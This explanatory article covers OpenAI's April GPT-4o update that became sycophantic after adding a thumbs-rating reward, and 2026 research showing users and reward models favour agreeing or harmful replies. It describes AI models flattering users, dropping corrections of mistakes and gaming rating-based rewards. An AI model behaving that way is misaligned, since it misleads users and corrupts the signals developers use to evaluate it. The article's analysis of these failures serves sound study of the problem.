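OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of past chats and newer training data. The new model did well on the company's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". The release process had no specific test for sycophancy,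 so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good offline and A/B results, and it decided to release the update.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, along with choices between answers and patterns of use. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do better in the test.

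Current and former employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to return each day. OpenAI said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about it before the release.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

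In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI suggests that the model became sycophantic because of the combined effect of several changes that had looked beneficial separately. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the effect. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI reports no results from retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would be the most direct test of that reward's effect.

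The idea that harmless changes can add up is plausible. Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of replies, the main reward favours an honest reply by 0.5, and each of two changes favours flattery by 0.3. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives:

| Rewards in use | Advantage of the honest reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.5 | 0.07% |
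| Main reward and one change | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Main reward and both changes | −0.1 | 23% |

A team that tested each change separately could easily miss the problem.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. However, they also describe the late-March version, which OpenAI restored, as sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the April update introduced the thumbs reward, as OpenAI says, that reward can't explain the March version's sycophancy.

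OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testers more influence, and consider letting volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction could catch flattery that people tire of, but counting daily return visits wouldn't be enough, since HH did well on those.

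### Harms that get a thumbs-up

People can penalise a harm only if they notice it. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the company's chatbot, Claude, might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

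The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Thumbs ratings may therefore reveal harms that people regret but miss, or even reward, harms they don't recognise.

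People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't show the same bias as the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies. This didn't much change how often the answers were harmful.

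Users may not recognise sycophancy even when they use a chatbot to solve a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people worked with a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one, and their ratings of helpfulness and reliability suggested that they largely missed the difference. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had corrected a mistaken theory that the participant still believed. Training on ratings like that would teach a model to stop correcting users' mistakes.

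Some people notice sycophancy and value it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9% of the online discussions it examined, but other users said the validation gave them emotional support.

The mix of people who leave ratings can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common among rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that better models give people fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 chats a month, 500 of them because the model failed at something simple, and 10 of the others are risky. If a new model prevents 300 of those failures and those 300 chats go unrated, the risky share rises from 1% to 1.4% with no increase in risky chats. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate this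 from other explanations, such as users becoming more open about their problems.

### Reactions and sycophancy in 2026

Removing users' ratings wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took a set of prompts that each contained a user's misconception and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts.

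Chatbots also remain sycophantic in recent tests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate conversations about 30 tasks, and the chatbot was flattering and agreeable on average for every task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) found that a chatbot generally gave more positive feedback on a piece of work when the user said they liked it. The effect was much weaker when the researchers gave the chatbot an objective persona.

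OpenAI still uses feedback to shape ChatGPT, though it reveals little about how. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. By August ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) described a model tuned to offer a correction when agreeing wouldn't be useful. Neither that announcement nor the short training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions whether OpenAI still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

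OpenAI describes using real conversations as tests. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built safety tests from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. In these tests, a user's complaint only helps to select the case, and a separate grader judges the new answer, so flattering the user no longer earns a higher score.

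Tests chosen this way can make a new model look better than it is. If the old and new models are equally accurate but make mistakes on different questions, the new one will seem far more accurate on a collection of the old one's mistakes. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult safety tests don't represent ordinary use. Complaints also miss cases in which a chatbot agreed with a mistake and the user was satisfied, so a company needs a random sample of conversations as well.
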